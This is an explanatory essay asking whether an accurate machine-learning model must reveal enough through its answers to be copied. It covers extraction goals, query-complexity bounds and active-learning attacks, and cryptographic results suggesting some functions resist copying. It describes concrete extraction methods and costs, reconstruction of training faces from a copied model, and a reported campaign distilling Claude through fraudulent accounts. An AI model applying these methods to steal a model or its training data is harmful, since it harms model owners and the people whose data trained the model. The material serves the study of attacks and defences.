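# Must an accurate model reveal enough through its answers to be copied?

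## What it means to copy a model from its answers

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns an answer, such as "spam". Its parameters are adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from data. Many owners keep the model on a server and charge for each query, so a customer can see the model's answer to any input but not its parameters. Model extraction is an attacker's attempt to build their own model, the copy, from these answers. The served model is the owner's model together with any changes the owner makes to its answers before users receive them.

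*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) traces the earliest such attack to 2005, when Lowd and Meek worked out the weights of simple two-class models by changing one feature of an input at a time. The modern attack dates from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues. They trained models in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, and then attacked those models. They copied a model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits in 70 seconds, using 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

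Owners have good reasons to keep their models secret. The most obvious is that a rival with a copy avoids most of the expense of developing a model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that the search for a good design and training method often costs more than the final training run, and gathering the data costs even more. Spam and fraud filters also depend on secrecy, because anyone with a copy can test messages on it in private until one gets through. A copy can also expose the people in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original's training set. Reconstructing them by querying the original directly would have taken around 800,000 queries.

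Makers of large language models also worry that a copy will have the original's abilities without its safeguards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, accused three rival laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October, it estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new defences cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

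### Four goals of an attacker

"Copy" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people who have different ones in mind.

An attacker may want only a copy that matches the served model's accuracy, which is how often it is right on the kind of inputs users send. Another goal is fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the served model, right or wrong. A third is functional equivalence, which means that the two models agree on every possible input, including those no user would send. The most demanding goal is to recover the served model's parameters.

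Take a spam filter and ten emails. The served model gets the last two wrong. Three attackers come back with three copies:

| Model | Emails it gets wrong | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served model | 9 and 10 | 80% | |
| Copy A | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Copy B | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| Copy C | none | 100% | 80% |

Copy A is exactly as good a spam filter as the original but a poor imitation of it, because the two models disagree on four emails out of ten. Copy C is a better filter than copy B and has lower fidelity for that reason. Jagielski and colleagues stress that a faithful copy has to reproduce the served model's mistakes, while an attacker who cares about accuracy would rather correct them.

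The conflict shrinks as the served model becomes more accurate. If two models are each right on 99 percent of inputs, they must agree on at least 98 percent, even if the maker of the second never queried the first. So for a very accurate model, the first two goals are nearly the same, and both are close to learning the task.

The other two goals remain separate. Copy B agrees with the served model on all ten emails but might differ on a string of random characters, in which case it is not functionally equivalent. Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different parameters. Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One network might compute $3\max(0, 2x)$ and another $1\max(0, 6x)$. Their parameters differ, but they give the same answer for every $x$, so no number of queries can tell them apart. Jagielski and colleagues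 conclude that exact recovery of a ReLU network from its answers is impossible, and that an attacker can at best recover a network that behaves identically.

Which goal matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a free spam filter needs accuracy, but an attacker trying to get a message past the original filter needs fidelity, especially near the boundary between "spam" and "not spam", so that a trick that works on the copy also works on the original.

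### The extraction experiment

Asking whether copying is unavoidable requires a definition of success. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines it using a game between an attacker and a server.

The server holds a secret function $f^*$. The attacker does not know $f^*$ but does know the hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ it belongs to, for instance all linear classifiers in 64 dimensions. In each round the attacker picks an input $x$, sends it, and gets back $f^*(x)$. After at most $q$ queries the attacker must stop and put forward a copy $\hat{f}$. An error measure, agreed before the game starts, gives the distance between $\hat{f}$ and $f^*$, and the attacker wins if that distance is at most $\varepsilon$. An attack succeeds against the whole class if, for every $f^*$ in $\mathcal{F}$,

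$$\Pr[\mathrm{Err}(\hat{f}) \le \varepsilon] \ge \gamma .$$

The probability is over the attacker's random choices. In words, $q$ queries are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the owner's function with probability at least $\gamma$, whichever function in the class it is.

The error measure, Err, determines the attacker's goal. If Err is the share of users' inputs on which the two functions differ, the goal is fidelity. If it is the distance between two lists of parameters, the goal is parameter recovery. Equal accuracy does not fit directly, since the comparison is always with $f^*$ rather than with the truth. Chandrasekaran and colleagues count only the queries, which are what a customer pays for, and put no limit here on how long the attacker may compute between them.

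Linear regression is the easiest case. The served model takes $d$ numbers and returns

$$f(x) = a_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d ,$$

so it has $d+1$ unknown parameters. Every answer is one linear equation in those unknowns, and $d+1$ independent equations have exactly one solution. Suppose $d = 2$. The attacker queries $(0,0)$ and gets 5, so $a_0 = 5$. The query $(1,0)$ returns 8, so $a_1 = 3$. The query $(0,1)$ returns 4, so $a_2 = -1$. That is the whole model, after three queries.

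The queries must be independent. If the attacker had sent $(2,0)$ as the third query, the answer, 11, would have been predictable from the first two answers, and $a_2$ would have remained unknown. With independent queries, the attack has $q = d+1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, so it never fails and leaves no error. The attacker reaches all four goals at once because different parameters here always define different functions. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the cost of training.

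### Labels, samples and queries

Most commercial models sort inputs into classes, and how much their answers reveal depends on the kind of label they return. A hard label names only the chosen class, such as "spam". A soft label also gives a probability for each class, such as "spam, 73 percent; not spam, 27 percent".

Soft labels can make a classifier as easy to copy as linear regression. Logistic regression, one of the most common two-class models, computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability $p$. An attacker who sees $p$ can recover the sum, which equals $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A soft label of 73 percent, for example, gives a sum of about 1, so the attacker has a linear equation, as with linear regression. Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of such models with $d+1$ queries each, 41 on average. The services they examined on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all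 returned these probabilities to many decimal places.

A hard label shows only which side of the boundary the input lies on. That slows the attacker down, but not by much for simple models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used 900 queries to extract a linear classifier with 64 inputs from hard labels alone, to within a distance of $10^{-4}$. With soft labels, about 65 queries would have been enough. At Amazon's price at the time, the 900 queries cost 9 cents.

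Learning theory studied problems like this long before anyone sold predictions, and three of its terms come up repeatedly in arguments about extraction. Most of what follows uses one example, a lender's model that approves every applicant whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a secret cutoff.

The first term is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced. The learner receives random inputs from a fixed distribution, each with its correct label. With high probability, it must produce a function that is wrong on only a small share of new inputs from the same distribution. In the lending example, the learner sees random applicants and whether each was approved, and guesses that the cutoff is the lowest approved score. The guess is wrong for more than 1 percent of applicants only if the examples include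 no one from the 1 percent who score just above the true cutoff. With 300 examples, the chance of that is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent.

VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures how flexible a hypothesis class is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For cutoffs it is 1, because some cutoff approves any single applicant and another rejects them, but no cutoff approves the lower-scoring of two applicants and rejects the higher. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3. The number of random examples a learner needs grows with this dimension, and the bounds on that number are very important to the case for universal copying.

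A membership query is a request for the answer on an input that the learner has chosen, and possibly made up. The term comes from work on learning sets, where the learner asks whether an item is a member. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the example of someone learning poker who lays out two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. Choosing the questions can save a lot of effort. An attacker trying to copy the lender's model can ask about a score of 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the reply, and keep halving the range. Seven queries narrow the cutoff to a band less than 0.01 wide. If scores are evenly spread, this is at least as accurate as the PAC learner's result from 300 random applicants, and it is certain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think membership queries are the right way to model an attacker because a prediction service will keep answering questions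 about made-up cases, whereas a human expert would soon tire of them.

### Information and feasible cost

Whether an accurate model must reveal enough to be copied involves two questions. The first is whether its answers contain enough information to determine the function the model computes. The second is whether an attacker can use that information with feasible resources.

For linear regression, the answer to both questions is yes. The model's answers contain enough information because the attacker knows the model is linear, so three answers determine a two-input model everywhere. If the secret function could be anything, its answer on one input would not determine its answer on any other. For the exact parameters of a ReLU network, the answer to the first question is no, so the second does not arise.

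A model's complete set of answers can determine its function even when finding that function takes too many queries to be practical. Angluin considers functions that return "yes" on exactly one string of $n$ binary digits and "no" on all the rest, like a password check. Each "no" rules out only one candidate, and Angluin proves that exact identification can take $2^n - 1$ membership queries. For 40 digits that is about 1.1 trillion queries, or some 110 million dollars at the price that made the linear classifier cost 9 cents. Jagielski and colleagues construct neural networks with the same property. One with two layers and a width of 15, reading 8-bit inputs, can need on the order of $256^5$ queries for functional equivalence, which is also about 1.1 trillion. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't establish whether the networks people actually train resemble them.

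The password example also shows that whether a copy succeeds depends on its purpose. A copy that always returns "no" differs from the original on one string in a trillion. It takes no queries to build, and its fidelity is almost perfect if users send strings at random, but it is useless to anyone who wants the password.

Copying a model takes computation as well as queries. An attacker who has enough answers to determine the function may still need an infeasible amount of computation to find it. Valiant built this concern into learning theory from the start by asking which classes of functions can be learned in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. There is no general account yet of the limits of extraction, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, judge current theory insufficient to quantify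 them.

That leaves room for three views. The first is that a useful model can always be copied, because accurate answers are good training data and an owner can't spoil them for the attacker without spoiling them for everyone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that there is "no free lunch" in defence. The second is that accuracy and secrecy can coexist, because some functions, such as the pseudorandom functions of cryptography, give correct answers to every query and still leave an attacker with limited computing power unable to predict the next one. On the third view, what matters is whether a copy costs the attacker less than the honest alternatives of paying for each answer or training a model from scratch.

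## The case that every useful model can be copied

The argument for universal copying starts from how the owner got the model in the first place:

1. A useful model answers accurately, and an accurate answer is a correct label for its input.
2. Inputs with correct labels are training data.
3. The owner got the model by running a training method on data of this kind.
4. So an attacker who runs the same method on the served model's answers will get a model that is about as good.

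The argument doesn't rely on any flaw in the service, since the attacker gets the same answers as honest customers. The attacker may even get labeled data more cheaply than the owner did, since owners often pay people to label data and an attacker pays only for queries.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants fidelity, meaning a copy that matches the served model, gets labels with no errors, because whatever that model returns counts as correct. If the attacker instead wants accuracy on the underlying task, the copy will pick up some of the model's mistakes, though a good model makes few.

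The four steps leave several premises unstated. One is that the attacker has inputs like the ones users send. Someone copying a spam filter can easily get emails, but someone copying a model that reads bone scans may struggle to get scans. The attacker also needs computing power comparable to the owner's, and has to know the hypothesis class, or at least a class that contains something close to the served model. The last premise is that the owner had no advantage beyond the labels. If the owner started from a better model than the attacker can get, or wrote part of the function by hand, the owner's success doesn't show that an attacker would succeed with labels alone.

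### How many random answers are enough

Learning theory puts numbers on the claim that labels are enough. Start with a finite hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the served function. The attacker draws random inputs from the same distribution as users' inputs, queries them all, and picks any function in $\mathcal{F}$ that agrees with every answer. If the number of queries $m$ satisfies

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

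then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the copy disagrees with the served model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of users' inputs.

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives a short proof. A function is bad if it disagrees with the served model on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad function matches one random answer with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it matches all $m$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The class contains at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ bad functions, so the chance that any of them matches all $m$ answers is at most $|\mathcal{F}|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

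The number of queries grows logarithmically with the size of the class. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a class twice as large needs only about 69 more queries. In the lecture notes *CSE 522*, Karlin (2017) states the same bound in bits. If $b$ bits are enough to write down any function in the class, the class has at most $2^b$ members, so $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most $b\ln 2$. The attacker therefore needs about 69 queries for each bit.

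Take a linear classifier with 64 weights of 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits in all. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, the attacker needs

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(1024\ln 2 + \ln 100\right) \approx 71{,}000$$

random queries. At the Amazon price of $0.0001 each, that is about $7.

A neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to write down. The same formula gives about 1.1 trillion queries, or $110 million, which is far more than it would cost to train a network of that size from scratch. The number of queries happens to be almost the same as for the 40-digit password check, but that was the number exact identification can require, while this one is enough for a copy that agrees with the network 99 percent of the time.

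Both worked cases give upper bounds, and an actual attack may need far fewer queries. The proof allows for every distribution of inputs and counts the risk from each bad function separately, although functions with nearly the same weights give nearly the same answers, so the same queries usually rule them out together. The formula is loose even for the lender's cutoff. With 1,000 possible cutoffs, it gives about 990 random applicants for an error of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, while the direct calculation gave 300.

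Copying a neural network can take far fewer queries than the formula gives. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, copied an image classifier with about 21 million parameters, using 45,000 queries and hard labels only. The copy agreed with the original on 96.8 percent of test images. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula gives around 7 billion queries for that level of fidelity. The comparison somewhat overstates the attack's efficiency, because the copy started from a network already trained on a large public collection of photographs and didn't have to learn everything from the answers.

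The bound also shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the hypothesis class. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calculates it for two classes of rules over 30 yes-or-no features, for an error of 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. If the rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, 752 random examples are enough. If the rule could be any function of the features, the formula gives about 14.9 billion. Only about 1.07 billion inputs are possible, so that attacker would do better to query each of them once.

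The finite formula has two limitations: it says nothing about weights that can be any real number, and it assumes that some function in the class fits every answer. A more general bound replaces the size of the class with its VC dimension $d$. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues state it, if the served model has error $\nu$, an attacker can learn a copy with error at most $\nu + \varepsilon$ from about

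$$\frac{d(\nu+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the underlying theory, $\nu$ is the share of labels that even the best function in the class gets wrong. For an attacker who wants fidelity, that share is zero if the served model belongs to the class and the owner returns its answers unaltered. The expression then falls to $d/\varepsilon$. The share is positive if the attacker has guessed the wrong class or the owner changes some answers.

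For a linear classifier with 64 weights, $d$ is 64. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expression at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ equals 6,400 with a perfect fit and 38,400 if the best available function gets 5 percent of the labels wrong. The imperfect fit makes copying harder, but an attacker could easily manage the sixfold increase here.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, showed that the logarithmic factors are unnecessary. They constructed a learner whose error matches a known lower bound, up to a constant, at every value of $\nu$. The lower bound means that for some classes and distributions, no learner working from random examples can do essentially better. Their constant is in the hundreds of millions, so the theorem establishes how the number of examples grows but doesn't help estimate how many a particular attack would need.

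None of these bounds includes computing time. The attacker in the proof picks a function that agrees with every answer, but the proof gives no method for finding one. Trying every candidate would mean testing $2^{1024}$ functions even for the small linear classifier. There is a faster method for linear classifiers, because each answer is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and standard software solves large systems of these quickly. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to work out, from any collection of past answers, which other inputs the classifier must accept or reject. Neural networks have no such guarantee of a fast solution, and the reason to think an attacker could find a good network is that the owner's training method already found one.

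### What choosing the queries adds

So far the attacker has sent random inputs, but it can also choose them, using membership queries. With the lender's cutoff, seven membership queries did at least as well as 300 random applicants, and the gap widens as the attacker seeks more precision. Narrowing the cutoff to a band one millionth wide takes 20 chosen queries. A learner who sees random applicants, with scores evenly spread, needs about 3 million of them to reach the same precision with 95 percent confidence. For a band of width $\varepsilon$, the number of chosen queries grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the number of random applicants grows with $1/\varepsilon$.

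Lecture slides from MIT give an example with many features. A model outputs "yes" only if certain of its $n$ switches are all on, and the attacker wants to know which ones. In each query, the attacker turns off one switch and leaves the rest on. If the answer changes to "no", that switch matters. With 30 switches, 30 queries recover the rule exactly, while the formula for random examples gives 508 for a copy with 5 percent error.

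A well-chosen query roughly halves the set of functions that are still possible. If an attacker could find such a query every time, learning the linear classifier's 1,024 bits would take 1,024 queries instead of 71,000.

Researchers had studied this kind of learning for decades under the name of active learning, in which the learner decides which labels to ask for. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any active learner that can invent its own inputs is already an extraction attack. The attacker runs the learner's program, forwards its queries to the server and keeps the function it produces. The attack has the same number of queries, error and chance of success as the original learner. For example, an algorithm that Kushilevitz and Mansour published in 1993 for learning decision trees over yes-or-no features becomes an attack on any service that offers such trees. The number of queries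 grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still presents extraction as a problem of adaptive query design. The equivalence also means that a class of models that no active learner can learn is safe from extraction.

To test the idea, Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with a published active-learning algorithm, which they implemented in about 50 lines of code. In each round, the algorithm approximates the set of weights consistent with the answers so far, then constructs an input that quickly shrinks this set. The attack that took 900 queries and 9 cents copied a classifier with 64 inputs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. A smaller classifier, for a breast cancer dataset, took 400 queries, while Lowd and Meek's 2005 method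 used more than 900 and produced a much less accurate copy. Every run of the new attack finished in under two minutes, so computing time is no obstacle to copying linear classifiers either.

The 900 queries also produced a closer copy than the 71,000 random ones would guarantee. The copy's weights and the original's, each scaled to length 1, were within $10^{-4}$ of each other. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, classifiers that close disagree on about 3 inputs in 100,000. They could disagree more often if many users' inputs fall near the boundary, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that the distance between weights does not reliably predict errors on real inputs.

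An attacker who gets only hard labels can't succeed with many fewer than 900 queries. Each answer has two possible values, so $q$ answers can form at most $2^q$ patterns and lead to at most $2^q$ different copies. It takes about $2^{840}$ copies to ensure that every possible linear classifier with 64 weights has a copy within $10^{-4}$ of it, so an attack that works on all these classifiers needs at least about 840 queries.

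Some services return more than a label, and the extra information can make a model easier to copy. A lender may have to tell a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision, and one common form of explanation is the nearest input that gets the opposite answer. Otto and colleagues prove that a single explanation of this kind can reveal a whole linear classifier. Suppose an applicant with features $(1,1)$ learns that the nearest point at which the decision changes is $(2,3)$. The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary must be the line through $(2,3)$ perpendicular to the direction $(1,2)$, which is $x_1 + 2x_2 = 8$. If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature, one explanation is not enough, but $d+1$ are enough for a classifier with $d$ inputs, or 65 for one with 64.

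An attacker copying a linear classifier doesn't need inputs like those of real users, because a prediction service also answers made-up ones. Made-up inputs can be a problem when people have to label them. According to the MIT slides, a 1991 attempt to train a neural network on handwritten characters involved having people label characters the network had generated, but people couldn't make sense of them.

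Choosing queries doesn't always help this much. If a lender approves only scores inside a secret band 0.01 wide, the attacker can't start halving the search range until a query lands in the band, which can take about 100 tries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that for some functions active learning needs as many labels as random sampling does.

Their own results for other model classes vary widely. On a dataset of census records, they copied a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary can curve, with 48 queries, compared with 10,901 for Tramèr and colleagues' method. They did this by repeatedly querying the input on which their current copy was least certain. Copying a decision tree on the same dataset took 244,188 queries when the service returned only labels. For deep neural networks, they say it is very hard to analyse how a query affects the set of remaining functions, and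 they leave the problem to future work.

### How well the premises hold for image classifiers

Oliynyk and colleagues tested most of the argument's premises on networks. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tried to copy each one using 180 combinations of copy design, images, number of queries and method of choosing queries.

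The results support the idea that usefulness makes a model easier to copy. The three served models were right on 91.8, 93.6 and 97.1 percent of test images. With 45,000 queries, copies of the same design reached fidelities of 90.6, 93.5 and 96.8 percent. The copies learned correct answers far more readily than mistakes. The copy of the best model reproduced 98 percent of its correct answers and 51 percent of its errors. The high fidelity is partly due to high accuracy, since two very accurate models agree on most images. It is therefore also a sign that the task is easy to learn for anyone with suitable images.

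Suitable images turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives the results for one design of copy, attacking the most accurate of the three models:

| Images the attacker sent | Fidelity after 1,000 queries | Fidelity after 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own training set | 82.7% | 95.4% |
| A harder set of photographs in the same ten categories | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 67.1% | 74.0% |

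Knowing the served model's exact design mattered much less. With the owner's training images and 45,000 queries, a copy with the same design reached 96.8 percent, only 1.4 points more than the smaller network in the table. At 1,000 queries, the smaller network was slightly ahead. For networks, then, the attacker seems to need a model class rich enough for the task, but not to know which one the owner used.

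Pretraining made a larger difference. The copies in the table began as networks already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. After 1,000 queries on the owner's training images, a simpler network trained from scratch reached a fidelity of 48.2 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for the pretrained copy. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But one pretrained copy was more accurate than the model it copied, at 96.7 percent against 93.6, probably because of its ImageNet training.

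*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) uses experiments in which the attacker starts with good data to argue that most of the success reported for extraction comes from that data. It argues that researchers should concentrate on attackers who hold between 0 and 5 percent of it. This is a fair objection to many estimates of how dangerous extraction is, but a weaker one to the claim that copying is possible, because many attackers can collect unlabelled inputs, and labels are often the expensive part.

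Chandrasekaran and colleagues state the general claim cautiously, writing that "accuracy might have to be sacrificed" to prevent extraction and calling for a deeper investigation. Their evidence for "no free lunch" is that they defeated particular schemes for altering answers, which is far from a proof that every possible defence fails. They recommend one family of defences, in which the chance of a wrong answer depends on the input, as the most promising direction for future work.

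The argument depends most on the premise that the owner had no advantage beyond the labels. The query bounds hold without it, but they show only that the answers contain enough information to determine a close copy, not that anyone can compute one. The main reason to expect that an attacker can compute one is that the owner produced the original from the same kind of data. That inference is weaker if the owner had better images or a better pretrained network, and the experiments on image classifiers suggest that such advantages can make a large difference. The inference fails if the owner built a secret into the function instead of learning the function from examples.

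## The case that accuracy and secrecy can coexist

*SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, uses the argument from usefulness to conclude that owners can't prevent model stealing. That argument covers every accurate model, so one counterexample refutes it. Cryptography provides one. A server can compute certain functions quickly and correctly on every input, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't predict even one new answer better than by tossing a coin.

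### A function that looks random

If a coin toss decided a function's "yes" or "no" answer to each possible input, nobody could predict its answer to a new input. But the list of answers would be too long to store, with $2^{128}$ entries for inputs of 128 binary digits. By 1984, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had shown how to get nearly the same unpredictability from a short secret key.

Their pseudorandom functions come in families, with one function $f_s$ for each key $s$. Anyone who has the key can compute $f_s(x)$ quickly. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell $f_s$ from a truly random function $R$, even with membership queries. Formally, let an algorithm $A$ query an unknown function and then output 1 or 0. For every efficient $A$, the difference

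$$\left|\Pr[A^{f_s}=1]-\Pr[A^{R}=1]\right|$$

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The superscript shows which function $A$ queries.

Suppose an owner picks a 128-bit key at random and sells yes-or-no answers from $f_s$. The model is perfectly accurate, because the right answer is whatever $f_s$ returns. Its answers also determine the key, in the sense that only one key fits them. A wrong key matches each answer about half the time, so each answer rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 answers, the expected number of wrong keys left is about one, and after 148 it is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. At the Amazon price of $0.0001 per query, 148 answers cost about 1.5 cents.

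The attacker still has to find the key. For a well-designed function, no publicly known method is much faster than trying keys one at a time, and a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The formula for random examples still holds, and gives about 9,300 answers for a copy with 1 percent error and 99 percent confidence. But it assumes that the attacker can find a function that fits the answers, which is infeasible for a pseudorandom function.

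An efficient attacker can't make even a rough copy. Suppose an efficient attack produced copies that agreed with $f_s$ on 60 percent of inputs. The attacker could run it against an unknown function and test the copy on 1,000 fresh inputs. If the function is pseudorandom, about 600 answers will match. If it is truly random, its answers on fresh inputs are coin tosses, so about 500 will match, and the chance of 550 or more is under one in a thousand. The attacker could therefore distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits this observation to Valiant's 1984 paper.

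By the same reasoning, the attacker can do at most negligibly better than guessing, and so fails at all four goals: accuracy, fidelity, functional equivalence and recovery of the parameters. The password check offered much weaker protection, because a copy that always returned "no" agreed with it almost everywhere.

### Simpler functions and neural networks

A pseudorandom function is an unusual product, but later work found that simpler functions and neural networks can be similarly hard to learn. In 1994, Kearns and Valiant published results on Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no inputs using AND, OR and NOT. A year later, Angluin and Kharitonov extended them to learners who choose their queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved hardness results for ReLU networks in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*. In the table, which starts with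 Valiant's observation, "small" means the size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

| Year | Functions with no efficient copying method | Assumption | Can the attacker choose queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Everything that small circuits can compute | One-way functions exist | Yes |
| 1994 | Small Boolean formulas; small finite automata | Factoring, or reversing RSA encryption, is hard | No |
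| 1995 | Small Boolean formulas | Some public-key cipher is secure even if attackers can have messages of their choice decrypted | Yes |
| 2022 | Small ReLU networks with two hidden layers | Learning with rounding is hard | No |
| 2022 | Small ReLU networks with a larger, fixed number of hidden layers | Decisional Diffie-Hellman, or learning with errors, is hard | Yes |

Kearns and Valiant treated decryption as the function to learn. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. One version of the RSA cipher encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two secret primes. Real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, but with the primes 5 and 11, $N$ is 55 and the number 2 encrypts to 8. Someone who knows the primes can work out that the decryption exponent is 27, and $8^{27}$ leaves a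 remainder of 2 when divided by 55. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the primes can still encrypt random numbers and collect pairs such as (8, 2), each a correctly labelled example of decryption. If such pairs were enough to learn decryption efficiently, anyone could break the cipher.

Raising a number to a large power takes too many steps for a small formula. Kearns and Valiant solved this by putting the results of most of those steps in the input. The function receives 8 and its successive squares, each reduced to its remainder: 8, 9, 26, 16, 36. Since $27 = 1+2+8+16$, decryption only requires multiplying the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers and taking the remainder, which is again 2. Anyone can compute the squares, so the longer input doesn't help a learner who sees random examples.

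An attacker who can choose queries can recover the secret exponent with one query per position. Each query is a list with 2 in one position and 1 in all the others, and the answer is 2 if the exponent uses that position and 1 if it doesn't. Angluin and Kharitonov avoided this weakness by starting from ciphers that resist attackers who can get messages decrypted. An owner who relied only on the difficulty of learning from random examples would have to stop attackers from choosing their queries. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) uses this idea to analyse defences that monitor queries.

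Neural networks add a further difficulty because they accept real numbers. Even if a network computes a pseudorandom function on strings of zeros and ones, an attacker might learn something by querying 0.5. Chen and colleagues close this gap with a technique from Daniely and Vardi. The network first rounds each input to a bit, according to whether it is positive or negative. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so there is a narrow band around zero where the rounding produces values in between. To hide them, the network computes

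$$F(z) = \max\bigl(0,\; f_s(\mathrm{round}(z)) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ is large whenever an input lies in that band, which forces the output to zero. The function $\mathrm{bad}$ doesn't depend on the key, so the attacker can compute it unaided. Every answer from $F$ is then something the attacker could have worked out from one answer of $f_s$ on a string of bits, and querying real numbers gains nothing.

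Chen and colleagues conclude that, for networks with six hidden layers, no efficient attacker can reduce a copy's average squared error to 1/16 on normally distributed inputs. A copy that always returns one half has an error of at most 1/4. Their result relies on the Diffie-Hellman assumption, which concerns powers in certain finite groups. An algorithm from 2021 efficiently learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from chosen queries. Chen and colleagues leave the depths in between as an open problem.

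Learning with errors, the alternative assumption, is a version of linear regression that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The secret is a list of whole-number weights. Each answer is a weighted sum plus a small random error, but the learner sees only its remainder after division by a fixed number. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover the weights. Learning with rounding is a variant that rounds each answer instead of adding a random error.

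Some results need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to learners that use noisy averages over the data, as many forms of gradient descent do. Jagielski and colleagues cite one such result for random deep networks, where the number of examples needed to learn the network grows exponentially with depth. Chen and colleagues prove another for networks with two hidden layers, but call their first proof "somewhat unconvincing". It relies on parity functions, which return whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd. Averages reveal almost nothing about that set, but each individual answer gives a linear equation, so an attacker can combine answers to solve for the set. Their second proof uses functions from learning with rounding, for which no similar shortcut is known.

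Queries also make some classes easy to learn, including the small decision trees mentioned earlier. Servedio describes another efficient algorithm that uses chosen queries to learn small rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" when inputs are evenly distributed. For such rules on arbitrary distributions, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that queries can't make a hard problem easy if certain one-way functions exist. A lender who uses a short list of rules therefore can't count on cryptographic hardness in general.

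### The assumptions behind the secrecy

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because no publicly known method for ordinary computers efficiently recovers the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, pseudorandom functions exist too.

Proving without unproven assumptions that accuracy and secrecy can coexist would settle whether P equals NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. It is easy to check that a key fits 148 answers, and if P equalled NP, it would be easy to find the key too. Servedio notes that an attacker could then efficiently learn anything a small circuit can compute. All the results in the table therefore need an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. The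 question was still open on 28 November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported speculation about unpublished AI results.

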